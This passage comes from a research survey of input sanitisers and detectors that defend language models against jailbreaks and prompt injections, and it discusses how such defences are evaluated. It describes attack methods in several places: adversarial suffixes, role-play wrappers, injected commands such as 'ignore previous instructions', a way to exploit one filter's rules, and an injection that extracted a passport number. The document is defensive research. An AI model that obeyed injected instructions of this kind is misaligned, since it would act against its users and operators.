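Liu and colleagues' experiments with different fillers show how misleading it can be to test only on attack prompts, where random filler looked best. On Llama 2, replacing discarded tokens with random ones instead of full stops cut PAIR's success rate from 16.7% to 1.7%, but it also cut the share of trivia questions answered from 97.0% to 67.4%. Random filler probably makes every prompt harder to understand rather than helping the model recognise harm, and models often respond to unclear prompts with an apology.

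One of the examples of a successful defence by IBProtector has the same problem. PAIR redrafted a harmful request until it was just a question from a content creator about how to reach a large audience online, and Llama 2 answered it helpfully. After IBProtector removed about a third of the words, Llama 2 replied that the question was unclear and potentially harmful. This counts as a success because the prompt came from an attack, but a real content creator who typed the same words would have got the same reply.

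The reward for harmless prompts in Kaneko and colleagues' method penalises incomprehensible rewrites, since they lead to poor answers, but it penalises the loss of a single detail less reliably. Suppose f reads the whole of C and names the missing file, and its answer has a similarity of 0.80 to the reference. S then drops the line that mentions the file, and f gives general advice on reading error logs, which scores 0.76. If the tidier prompt also brings the answer's style closer to the reference, raising the score by 0.05 to 0.81, the rewrite without the file earns the higher reward. Kaneko and colleagues report no measure of whether a rewritten prompt keeps the user's meaning.

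*SAGE* discourages copying by subtracting a fixed penalty whenever the rewriter returns the original query. A sanitiser should return C unchanged, so the same penalty would force it to alter prompts that need no cleaning. A reward for staying close to the original would protect C but would also preserve the detective story in B. A better approach may be IBProtector's penalty for changing the target model's predictions, which compares responses rather than wording. If this penalty applied only to harmless prompts, it would discourage changes that affect the answer, and it would not protect the wrapper of an attack.

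## Deleting injected or appended text

A sanitiser that only deletes text can't answer the prompt by mistake or invent content, as one that rewrites can. SecurityLingua and IBProtector also delete text, but they do it by selecting the important words or tokens to keep, whereas the methods below look for text that doesn't belong and remove only that.

Deletion works when the attacker added text to a clean prompt c without changing c. All the words of c are then still in x, in their original order, and removing the others restores c exactly. If the attacker encrypted the request with a cipher or reworded it throughout, no set of deletions will recover it. Deletion can also change the meaning of what remains, as dropping the "not" from the pawn-shop prompt would.

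### Filtering out suffixes

Input A, a request followed by an unreadable suffix, suits deletion best. Khachaturov and Mullins (2025), in *Adversarial Suffix Filtering*, clean such prompts in three steps:

1. A segmentation model splits the prompt into sentence-like pieces. It copes with missing or strange punctuation.
2. A BERT classifier labels each piece as ordinary or adversarial.
3. The system deletes the adversarial pieces and joins up the rest.

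Two rules correct the labels before deletion. They keep a single flagged piece that falls between two ordinary ones, and any piece that contains only the word "question" or "answer".

Khachaturov and Mullins built the training data by appending 419,429 known suffixes to everyday instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset. They knew where each instruction ended, so they could label the pieces without a teacher model. If a piece straddled the boundary, they labelled all of it adversarial.

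To test the filter, they generated 20 suffixes for each harmful request and counted the attack as successful if any of the 20 worked. The success rates, in per cent, were:

| Target model | No defence | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 81.1 | 1.8 |
| Llama 2 7B, stronger suffix generator | 93.1 | 4.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 92.1 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4, stronger suffix generator | 18.4 | 3.9 |

The paper's abstract claims a reduction to below 4%, which is not true of GPT-3.5. However, the test is severe because the attacker gets 20 tries. If the tries were independent, a failure rate of just 0.9% per suffix would produce the 16.9%. The test is easier in another respect, because the suffixes came from the same family of generators that produced much of the training data.

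The filter removed the whole suffix in 76.4% of cases and returned an empty prompt in 2.9%. In one failure, it left two words of the suffix, "involves grammar", at the end of a request about teaching children to use firearms, and GPT-3.5 still complied. Deletion in general has this weakness, because the remaining part of an attack may still work and may look more natural than the full attack.

An attacker could exploit the rule about single flagged pieces by adding a harmless sentence after the suffix. The filter would then keep the suffix if the segmentation model had treated it as one piece. Khachaturov and Mullins argue that suffixes placed between ordinary sentences rarely work, but they don't report an attack designed to exploit the rule.

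The filter changed accuracy on ordinary benchmarks by between +0.8% and −5.1%. Khachaturov and Mullins attribute most of the changes to noise, but the largest drops were on tasks that compare the probabilities of fixed answers. These tasks involve no random generation, so the filter probably caused the drops by deleting parts of harmless questions. Khachaturov and Mullins acknowledge that unusual phrasing can cause false alarms, so input C, the messy error log, is at greater risk than these questions.

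### Erase-and-check

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced erase-and-check, which removes tokens from the end of the prompt one at a time, up to a maximum of d. It rejects the prompt if a second model, the safety filter, flags the full text or any shortened version, so it doesn't need to find where the suffix begins.

Suppose an attacker adds three nonsense tokens to a request, each word counts as one token, and d is 4:

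| Tokens erased | What the filter reads | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | How do I commit mail fraud zq vel orm | Safe (fooled) |
| 1 | How do I commit mail fraud zq vel | Safe (fooled) |
| 2 | How do I commit mail fraud zq | Safe (fooled) |
| 3 | How do I commit mail fraud | Harmful |

The procedure stops at the fourth check and rejects the prompt. The suffix caused the filter to miss the first three versions, but this doesn't change the outcome because one version is always the request without the suffix.

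Let h(P) be 1 if the filter flags the request P and 0 if it doesn't, and let EC be the verdict of the whole procedure. For every suffix α of at most d tokens,

EC(P ⊕ α) ≥ h(P)

The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows everything about the filter, since the suffix can't affect a check that doesn't include it. It also makes the method easy to evaluate, because the share of plain harmful requests that the filter flags is a lower bound on the share that erase-and-check will flag under any attack of this kind. A filter based on Llama 2 flagged 92% of 520 plain harmful requests, and a fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small classifier, flagged all of 120.

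These figures depend on the requests. If an attacker words a request so that the filter misses it even without a suffix, h(P) is 0 and the guarantee offers no protection. The guarantee also doesn't cover suffixes longer than d tokens. Raising d adds little computation, but it means checking shorter fragments of harmless prompts, some of which will look harmful. For example, erasing the last seven words of "How do I make a bomb disposal robot for a school science project" leaves "How do I make a bomb". Such false alarms were rare in Kumar and colleagues' tests. Even with d as high as 30, at least 97% of harmless prompts passed with the Llama 2 filter and 98% with DistilBERT.

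If the attacker can insert a block of text anywhere, the number of versions to check grows with n × d, where n is the length of the prompt. If the attacker can scatter single tokens throughout the prompt, it grows with nᵈ. Erase-and-check with DistilBERT took 28 seconds per prompt against six scattered tokens and 0.3 seconds against an inserted block of up to 30 tokens. The computation grows exponentially only for scattered tokens, although Khachaturov and Mullins describe erase-and-check as exponential without this qualification.

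Kumar and colleagues also offer faster versions without a guarantee. One checks a random 30% of the shortened prompts, and it still detected over 90% of attacks with 20-token suffixes. Another repeatedly erases the token whose removal most increases the filter's harmfulness score, and it detected over 94% after nine rounds.

The first version that the filter flags may still contain part of the suffix, so it isn't necessarily the original request. The guarantee also offers little protection against input B, because the detective story is much longer than 20 tokens and surrounds the request instead of following it.

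### Exact pairs for prompt injection

Researchers can make exact pairs (x, c) for prompt injections by inserting an instruction into a clean document c to produce x, so they don't need a teacher model to infer the intended meaning.

In *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) made their training pairs from about 19,000 Alpaca examples that have an instruction and a separate text to apply it to. They inserted the instruction and text of one example into the text of another. Some injections had no lead-in, some followed a phrase such as "ignore previous instructions", and some followed a fake answer that made the original task look finished. They placed most injections at a random point in the text and the rest at the start or end. The training set also included a copy of every text with no injection, so that the filter would learn to leave clean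 documents unchanged.

They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on this data to minimise

−log p(c | u, x)

where u is the user's task. DataFilter therefore reads the task as well as the document, and writes out the document without the injection.

DataFilter is trained only to delete text, but it can still invent content because it writes its output instead of marking words for removal. Early versions deleted an injection and then continued the document with invented sentences. Wang and colleagues reduced this by cutting the end off the clean text in 20% of the attacked examples and removing all of it in another 15%, which taught the model to stop where its source stopped.

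The main test was AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a model acts as an agent, using tools such as email and online banking to carry out tasks, and the injections are in the text that the tools return. With GPT-4o as the agent, the strongest of four attacks succeeded 42.5% of the time without a defence, and none succeeded more than 1.2% of the time with DataFilter. When there was no attack, DataFilter reduced the share of tasks completed only from 81.4% to 79.4%. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4o's win rate was 54.0% without the filter and 54.1% with it.

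DataFilter also worked against kinds of injection that weren't in its training data. On SEP, a benchmark that hides an extra instruction or question in a text, six kinds of injection succeeded 69% to 95% of the time against Llama 3.1 8B without the filter, and 2.4% to 4.6% of the time with it. Three of the six were absent from the training data. These attacks weren't optimised against the filter, however, and an adaptive attack on AgentDojo still succeeded 83% of the time.

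### Other ways to find the injection

*PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a general-purpose language model without any further training. The model checks whether a document contains an injected prompt and, if so, copies it out. The copy may differ from the original in spacing or punctuation, so a program searches the document for the same words in the same order, allowing any characters between them, and deletes the match. Only this program edits the document, so the model can't add text to it. However, the loose matching could delete legitimate text that lies between two of the words.

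On AgentDojo, with GPT-4.1 as the agent and no defence, at least one of four attacks achieved its goal in 54.5% of cases. When GPT-4.1 also searched for injections, none of the attacks succeeded. As a detector, GPT-4.1 missed 0.13% of contaminated texts and wrongly flagged 0.56% of clean ones.

The accuracy of this approach depends heavily on the model. GPT-3.5 missed 60% of contaminated texts because it lacked a definition of "prompt injection". Adding one cut this to 16% but raised false alarms from 0.06% to 11%. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, wrongly flagged 63% of clean texts, and with its reasoning mode on it missed 76% of contaminated ones. Qwen3-32B made almost no errors of either kind.

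Wang and colleagues built their own version of PromptArmor because no code was available, and got less favourable results. With no attack, the defence lowered the share of AgentDojo tasks that GPT-4o completed from 81.4% to 72.2%, because it sometimes deleted harmless content. Shi and colleagues report task completion only under attack, where PromptArmor improved it. A difference in instructions may explain some of the lost content. Shi and colleagues say their model can compare the document with the user's task, but the question Wang and colleagues asked mentions only the document.

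*CommandSans* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) deletes every instruction addressed to an AI system, whether or not it is malicious. In one example, an email asks John to post his application and make a payment, then tells his email assistant to forward his bank statements to a stranger. The sanitiser should keep the requests to John and remove the one to the assistant.

CommandSans is an encoder with 279 million parameters that labels each token as part of an instruction to an AI or not. It can't follow instructions, so an attacker can't disable it simply by telling it to stop. The basic version was trained on 4,000 harmless examples from two public datasets, in which GPT-4 had marked the instructions to an AI. These labels are approximate training targets (pseudo-targets), though manual checks found under 5% of them wrong. A second version, CommandSans*, was also trained on 5,431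 synthetic tool outputs that contained injections.

On AgentDojo, CommandSans* cut attack success from 34.7% to 3.5% for GPT-4o and from 16.0% to 0.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A similar model trained to recognise *malicious* instructions reduced GPT-4o's rate only to 21.9%, which suggests it is easier to learn who an instruction is for than whether it is harmful. Das and colleagues report no significant loss of usefulness. With no attack, GPT-4o completed more tasks with either version of CommandSans than without it, but Gemini's completion rate fell from 79.4% to 74.2% with CommandSans* and to 68.0% with the basic version. AgentDojo has only 97 tasks, so some of this variation is probably chance.

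The extra training data didn't always help. On BIPIA, a benchmark of injections hidden in emails, tables, articles and code, attack success was 57.1% without a defence, 13.8% with the basic version and 26.5% with CommandSans*. Neither version helped much with questions about code, because they removed the malicious instruction but left the malicious code that came with it.

Das and colleagues used SEP's clean originals to check how accurately the sanitiser restored a text. Both versions returned the exact original in 82% of cases. This check requires exact pairs, but it catches lost details that a measure of attack success would miss.

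Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PISanitizer*, use the injection's own influence to find it. Their method is for long documents, in which an injected sentence is a tiny part of the text. It needs no training:

1. Llama 3.1 8B receives the document with an order to do anything the document tells it to do.
2. The model generates a single token.
3. The system measures how much attention the model paid to each token of the document while generating that one.
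4. It groups neighbouring tokens with high attention and deletes the group with the highest peak, if that peak is above a threshold.
5. It repeats the process up to five times, in case there are several injections.

If aₖ(l, i) is the attention on token k from head i of layer l, and each layer has H heads, the score is

sₖ = max over l of (1/H) Σᵢ aₖ(l, i)

The system averages attention within each layer and uses the highest of these averages, so that uninformative layers don't dilute the signal. Geng and colleagues argue that this puts the attacker in a dilemma, because a more compelling injected instruction should attract more attention and so be easier to detect.

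PISanitizer was tested on six tasks with documents of about 4,000 to 20,000 tokens, including question answering, summarising and code completion. Optimised injections succeeded 82% to 100% of the time against Llama 3.1 8B without a defence, and at most 2% of the time with PISanitizer. Scores on clean documents didn't change on any task. Under attack, code completion recovered less fully than the other tasks, scoring 0.35 to 0.40 compared with 0.42 on clean documents.

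### Instructions that the user wants followed

PISanitizer's design relies on Geng and colleagues' assumption that a document normally "would not contain instructions", but emails often do. Suppose Anna writes, "Please move Friday's meeting to Monday and tell the others." If the user has asked for a summary of the day's email, the agent should mention Anna's request but not carry it out. If the user has asked the agent to do whatever Anna needs, it should carry out the request. The clean version of the email therefore depends on the user's task u as well as the text x, so it is c(u, x) rather than c(x).

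CommandSans should keep Anna's sentence because she is writing to a person, but would delete it if she knew that an agent read the user's mail and addressed the request to the agent. PISanitizer might delete the sentence in either case, because it is the only instruction in the email and would attract the most attention. *PARSE* (2026), which describes a sanitiser for professional documents, offers the untested hypothesis that CommandSans may also mistake the "shall" of a contract for an injected command. Even an error log like C can contain useful commands, such as an instruction to reinstall a package.

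DataFilter is better placed to judge which instructions to keep because it reads the user's task. When Wang and colleagues trained a version without the task, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded, but only because the filter removed everything that resembled an instruction. Such a filter would delete the harmless items in an AgentDojo email titled "TODOs for the week". But in DataFilter's training pairs the inserted instruction is always foreign, so the filter gets little practice in keeping an instruction because the user wants it carried out.

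Knowing the user's task isn't always enough to identify an injection. If the user says "pay this month's bills", a forged invoice fits the task as well as a genuine one, and they differ in who sent them. Wang and colleagues found that some injections got past DataFilter because they were written to look like a necessary step in the user's task.

The user wrote all of inputs A, B and D, so there is no trusted task to compare the rest against. Shi and colleagues treat jailbreaks as a separate problem from injections. If a user typed D into a system protected by DataFilter, the filter would treat D as the trusted task and leave it unchanged.

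Deletion can still clean A because its suffix looks different from the request, even though both come from the same person. It could also reduce B to its question about mail fraud, if that question appears intact in the prompt. But a filter trained on gibberish is unlikely to flag a fluent detective story, and one that did flag such stories would also strip them from a novelist's prompts. The only way to delete the harm in D is to delete the request, which amounts to blocking it.

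## How sanitisers are evaluated

A sanitised prompt usually has no correct version to compare it with, so researchers judge a sanitiser by its effects. They look at how the target model responds to attacks and to harmless prompts, how much of the user's meaning survives, and how much overhead the extra step adds. No single measure is enough, because a useless sanitiser can get a perfect score on any one of them.

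### What each measure misses

A sanitiser that returns an empty output stops every attack, because the target model never receives the request. A low attack success rate is therefore weak evidence of a good sanitiser unless evaluators also check the target model's answers to harmless prompts.

Accuracy on harmless questions can hide refusals. When Li and colleagues put a perplexity filter in front of GPT-4, average accuracy on four sets of exam-style questions fell only from 69.7% to 69.5%. But the filter refused 8.3% of the questions, including 18.6% of the school mathematics problems. The accuracy figures evidently exclude refused questions, because on one set the filter refused 5.7% of the questions and accuracy was still 96.1%, which would be impossible if refusals counted as wrong answers.

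Ratings of answer quality can also miss refusals of harmless prompts. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) tested 15 defences, alone and combined. With the most secure combination, GPT-5.4-mini's quality score on everyday instructions rose by 1.4%, but the model refused 7.6% of 250 harmless prompts from a set designed to look borderline. Without defences, it refused none.

A similarity score between x and S(x) is meant to show whether the meaning survived. For a harmless prompt, a high score is a good sign, although the score can stay high when a "not" is lost or an error code changes. For an attack, a high score may mean that the attack survived too, as it did when a paraphraser turned the criminal mastermind into an "accomplished criminal strategist".

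Extra computation and delay are easier to measure. In Li and colleagues' tests, SmoothLLM with ten altered copies of each prompt added 4,260 tokens and a delay of 2 seconds, or half a second if the copies ran in parallel. Erase-and-check added about 9,000 tokens. Average response times can be misleading, though. One pair of detectors in Luo and Han's tests cut the average response time for harmless instructions by 0.02 seconds, probably because some were blocked and needed no answer.

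### Two checks that need no reference

Ordinary text should pass through a sanitiser unchanged, and a second pass should change nothing that the first pass left. In symbols,

S(x) = x for every harmless x

S(S(x)) = S(x) for every x

The first check requires only a set of everyday prompts. The set should include messy prompts like input C, the error log, because a sanitiser that leaves tidy questions unchanged may still damage a log. Requiring S(x) to equal x exactly is too strict for a paraphraser, but one can compare the target model's answers to x and S(x) instead. For a sanitiser that extracts the user's intention, the equivalent check is whether it returns a short, plain request intact.

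The second check also works on attacks. If an attacker nests a request inside two layers of role-play and the sanitiser removes one layer on each pass, the output of the first pass wasn't clean. With harmless prompts, failing the check means the sanitiser keeps altering the text on each pass. The random masking described earlier would leave about 15 wrong tokens in a 500-token log on the first pass and damage about as many again on the second.

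Useless sanitisers can pass these checks as well:

| Sanitiser | Attack success | Answers to harmless prompts | Similarity to the input | Ordinary text unchanged? | Second pass changes nothing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns an empty text | 0% | Useless | None | No | Yes |
| Returns the prompt as it came | As with no defence | As with no defence | Perfect | Yes | Yes |
| Paraphrases faithfully | Often high for role-plays | Mostly good | High | No | Rarely |
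| Leaves harmless prompts alone and replaces each attack with one request that f always refuses | 0% | As with no defence | Low on attacks | Yes | Yes |

The sanitiser in the last row is in effect a perfect detector. It does everything an operator could want but recovers none of what the attacker asked. Only a test with known original prompts can measure how much a sanitiser recovers.

### Tests with known seed requests

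When researchers have built a jailbreak x from a seed request r, they can compare the sanitised prompt S(x) with r to measure how well the sanitiser undoes that particular jailbreak. A word-by-word comparison would penalise a correct S(x) that is worded differently from r, so it is safer to compare the target model f's responses to the two prompts. The most informative pairs are those where f refuses r but answers x. The share of these for which f refuses S(x) measures the sanitiser's contribution separately from the target model's own refusals.

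The separation matters because f may also answer r, as Dolly did. Luo and Han sent 100 plain harmful requests up to 15 times each. Vicuna, an old open model, gave a harmful answer to 83 of them, and GPT-4o did so for 7.

Seed tests have the same gaps as training data built from seeds. They cover only known disguises, leave out input D and rarely include harmless role-play, such as a novelist's. To fill the last gap, researchers can put harmless requests into the same wrappers and check that they still get answers. Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn did this for detectors in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (2025), using a test set in which harmless, borderline and harmful prompts each appear both plainly and in disguise. Some commercial detectors could barely tell harmless prompts from harmful ones when both were disguised, because they had learned to recognise the wrapper.

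### A stream of 100,000 prompts

Li and colleagues' GPT-4 results show why the two kinds of error need to be counted in the same units. With no defence, their four kinds of attack succeeded 34%, 4%, 0% and 78% of the time, a mean of 29%. With SmoothLLM, the rates were 19%, 4%, 0% and 56%, a mean of about 20%, but accuracy on the exam-style questions fell from 69.7% to 58.0%.

Now imagine a service that receives 100,000 prompts, of which 500 are attacks:

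successful attacks avoided: 500 × (0.29 − 0.1975) ≈ 46

additional wrong answers: 99,500 × (0.697 − 0.580) ≈ 11,600

The defence produces about 250 wrong answers for every successful attack it prevents. That trade-off could be reasonable for attacks seeking help with mass-casualty weapons, but hardly for those seeking rude poems.

The calculation assumes that the 500 attacks are an even mix of the four kinds, that each attacker tries once, and that the benchmark's success rates hold on the service. Real attackers would favour the attacks that work best, and if all 500 used the strongest one, SmoothLLM would prevent 110 of them. The 0.5% share of attacks is also invented, and at 5% there would be about 24 wrong answers for each attack prevented.

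The most doubtful assumption is that everyday prompts are damaged as much as exam questions, in which one altered character can change a number. Many chat requests would survive a few typos. But the figure of 11,600 is calculated as if every harmless prompt were answered, and SmoothLLM refused 4.1% of the questions. Counting those refusals as failures raises the loss to about 14,400 correct answers. Kaneko and colleagues also found that SmoothLLM made harmless answers worse, raising Llama 3's perplexity on human-written answers from 7.4 to 10.2, so the damage isn't limited to exam questions.

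Other defences do far better on the same data. Erase-and-check would prevent about 129 successful attacks but cause 400 extra wrong answers and 3,800 refusals. Judging by its own figures, SecurityLingua would prevent nearly 140 with no loss of accuracy.

### Counting tries

A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so the attack success rate depends on how many tries the attacker gets. Let I(d, n) be 1 if the judge finds a harmful answer to request d on try n, and 0 otherwise. With D requests and N tries each, researchers report either of these:

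average rate: (1/DN) Σ Σ I(d, n)

any-success rate: (1/D) Σ maxₙ I(d, n)

If exactly one of ten answers to each request is harmful, the average rate is 10%, but the any-success rate (the share of requests with at least one harmful answer) is 100%. On Vicuna, the any-success rate for harmful requests with no jailbreak was 58% after 5 tries, 83% after 15, 94% after 36 and 98% after 80. Luo and Han therefore give competing attacks the same number of queries.

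*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) reports a similar spread. A judge scored ten answers to each prompt, and for nearly one prompt in five the scores spanned the whole scale. Scoring only one answer per prompt can therefore make a system look much safer than it is.

Small samples add to the uncertainty. If all 50 attacks in a test fail, as happened in some of the tests described earlier, the true attack success rate could still be as high as 6%.

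### Judge error

Evaluators use programs to judge answers because nobody can read them all. Kaneko and colleagues scored the same answers with Llama Guard, a set of rules, and BERTScore, which measures similarity to reference texts. For PAIR against an undefended Llama 3, the attack success rates were 0.98, 0.81 and 0.69 respectively. The choice of judge can even change whether a defence appears to help. Under another attack, LLMStinger, paraphrasing lowered the success rate from 0.99 to 0.95 according to Llama Guard but raised it from 0.82 to 0.88 according to the rules.

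Suppose a judge recognises a share b of the harmful answers and wrongly flags a share a of the safe ones. If the true attack success rate is s, the measured rate m is

m = bs + a(1 − s)

If a judge detects 90% of successful attacks and wrongly counts 3% of failed ones as successes, a perfect defence gets a measured attack success rate of 3%, and one that lets 2% of attacks through gets 4.7%. At such low rates, most reported successes are mistakes by the judge.

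Li and colleagues' results seem to show that small differences in measured attack success can be unreliable. Their hand-written jailbreaks never succeeded against the three undefended models, but succeeded 3%, 4% and 2% of the time when a jailbreak detector was added. A detector can only block prompts, so it can't have made the jailbreaks work. The difference must come from the judge or from chance variation in the answers. A gap of a few points between two defences on a single attack could have the same causes.

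Correcting for a and b is simple if they stay constant, but a sanitiser can change them by garbling prompts. Judges that search for refusal phrases often misclassify the target model's replies to garbled prompts.

### Replayed, transferred and adaptive attacks

The easiest test replays previously collected attack prompts. *JailbreakBench* (2024) archives such prompts so that different teams can test their defences on the same ones. In a transferred attack, the attacker searches for new prompts on a model without the defence, then sends them to the defended system. Only an adaptive attack runs the search on the whole defended system, f(S(x)).

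Test results can depend heavily on whether a defended model faces replayed attacks or new ones optimised against it. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind had 1,799 prompts containing injections that they had optimised against Gemini 2.0, and 92% succeeded against that model. Only 18% succeeded when replayed on Gemini 2.5, which had had extra training against injections. The team then searched for new injections against Gemini 2.5 itself, and the best one stole a passport number from the conversation in 94.6% of test cases involving a shared calendar event and 53.6% of those involving email. The scenarios weren't identical to those in the replayed set, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the team says the replayed test alone would have led it to the wrong conclusion.

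Transferred attacks can be just as misleading. Chen and colleagues attacked Llama 3 8B behind a perplexity filter. With the same search budget, the attack succeeded 88.0% of the time when they searched against the whole system, and 8.0% when they searched against the model alone and then transferred the attack.

The main studies of sanitisers differ in whether they test against attacks adapted to the defence. Li and colleagues used JailbreakBench's attacks, and their suffixes for attacking GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came from open models. Khachaturov and Mullins generated suffixes without reference to their filter. The tests of restoration from the answer, self-denoised smoothing and IBProtector used several kinds of transferred attack but only one adaptive attack, PAIR. Wang and colleagues tested DataFilter against both ready-made and adaptive injections. Kaneko and colleagues set the most demanding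 test by running all their iterative attacks on the defended system. Luo and Han chose the attacks for their comparison by their strength on undefended models, and acknowledge that they may have missed attacks aimed at particular defences.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) retested existing defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections and found that stronger adaptive attacks bypass them.

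### Gradient masking

An adaptive attack can fail even though the defence still has the weakness it targets. The attack's search needs feedback on which changes to the prompt bring it closer to success, and a defence can disrupt that feedback without fixing the weakness. Researchers call this gradient masking because many searches follow gradients, but it also affects searches that don't. The voting in MaskPure had this effect, and Chen and colleagues suspect that the randomised defences they tested did too.

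Shi, Lin and colleagues tried three adaptive attacks on each of eight defences. In eight of the 24 combinations, the adaptive attack did worse than the transferred one. An attacker who knows the defence can always send the transferred attack, so those eight results overstate the defences' strength. The team suspects that the defended system gave the adaptive attacks' search a poor signal.

One safeguard is therefore to test transferred attacks too and report whichever attack does better. Another is to let the attacker change more of the input. If robustness then goes up, the search must be failing, because every smaller change is still available. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, a study of image purifiers, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran this check and also tripled the length of the search to see whether it had stopped too early.

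### Comparison at equal harm to clean inputs

Almost any damage to an input will disrupt some attacks, so a new purifier is useful only if it disrupts more of them than a crude method that does as much harm to clean inputs. Lin, Guo and colleagues made this comparison.

They tested an agent built on Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images. It had to choose a named product from five on a picture of a web shop, while an attacker altered the photograph of a wrong product. The *clean cost* h of a defence is the accuracy that it loses on unaltered pages. For a purifier S, the rival T is a cheap transformation, such as JPEG compression, at the strongest setting for which

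h(T) ≤ h(S)

The purifier, a diffusion model run for four steps, reduced the agent's performance on clean pages by 3.0 percentage points. Against attacks hardened to survive ordinary web processing, the agent chose correctly on 85.0% of 60 attacked pages. With JPEG compression, coarser colours or added noise, set to cause a matching drop on clean pages, it chose correctly on at most 40.0%. Much harsher JPEG compression raised this to 68.3% but reduced clean performance by 7.5 points, so a comparison that didn't match the drop on clean pages would have made the purifier's lead look much smaller.

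A more elaborate purifier, which estimates how much noise each picture needs, did not pass. It kept 56.7% of the pages correct, while a single fixed noise level that reduced performance on clean inputs by the same amount kept 75.0%.

The four-step purifier also kept its advantage over JPEG compression under an adaptive attack, though both scored lower. Over a wider set of attacks, the purifier fell from 87.5% to 57.5% and JPEG compression from 40.0% to 8.3%. The 57.5% is an upper limit, since a better search might find more successful attacks.

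The same comparison would be easy to run on text. The simple baselines could be deleting random words, asking for a plain paraphrase or adding a safety reminder, each adjusted until it harms ordinary prompts as much as the sanitiser does. Studies of text sanitisers more often compare methods at default settings or at the same rate of damage to the prompt, neither of which ensures equal harm to ordinary prompts. A matched comparison would also have tested IBProtector's different fillers more fairly.

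### Sanitising compared with detection

A detector is a harder baseline to beat than JPEG compression. Mariaccia and colleagues asked general-purpose models whether prompts were harmful. GPT-4 recognised about 87% of harmful prompts, both plain and disguised, and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless ones. Specialised detectors did worse. LLM Guard caught about 80% of jailbreaks but almost no plainly worded harmful requests. (The summary table swaps these two columns, as the breakdown by topic shows.) Newer models and detectors have since replaced those tested, and none of the attacks was adaptive.

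Luo and Han's comparison is more direct and also favours detection. Prompt Guard, a detector with only 86 million parameters, cut attack success by an average of 54% and lowered answer quality by 0.8%. The gentlest prompt modification cut attack success by 12% and lowered quality by 1.5%. Even the strongest cut attack success by only 30%, and it lowered quality by 14%. But nearly all of these modifications add a warning or a protective string to the prompt, so the comparison provides little evidence about sanitisers that remove the attack.

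Most of the evidence for such a sanitiser comes from Li and colleagues. On GPT-4, their fine-tuned detector let through 6% of attacks and refused 2.1% of harmless questions, while SecurityLingua let through 1.5% and refused none. But they built both systems and did not test either against an adaptive attack.

Mariaccia and colleagues also report that newer models often answer prompts that they classify as harmful, as MPT-30B did in the tests of intention analysis. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so for up to 30% of such prompts and Mistral Large for more than half. A sanitiser that first gets a verdict from the target model f and acts on it may therefore block more harmful prompts than one that leaves f to decide whether to answer.

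Sanitising has a clearer advantage over blocking for prompt injections than for jailbreaks. If a detector finds an injected line in a long email and blocks the email, the user's task fails and the attacker has at least caused a nuisance. A filter that deletes the line lets the agent finish the task. A jailbreak prompt usually contains no legitimate task to complete, so sanitising helps only when the detector flags a harmless prompt by mistake. In that case, a slightly altered prompt may serve the user better than a refusal.

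No major developer appears to document a stage that rewrites chat prompts for safety before the model answers. Google DeepMind comes closest, with an experiment in which Shi, Lin and colleagues had a second model paraphrase the material that Gemini 2.0 retrieved. This was only marginally successful against transferred attacks, and they don't present it as part of the product. For Gemini 2.5, they describe adopting further training on attacks, alongside guardrails outside the model. Anthropic has published work on classifiers that filter inputs and outputs, and SecurityLingua, which came partly from Microsoft, is a research system. Companies may well rewrite prompts without saying so, since outsiders can't examine the monitoring systems that large developers run in-house.
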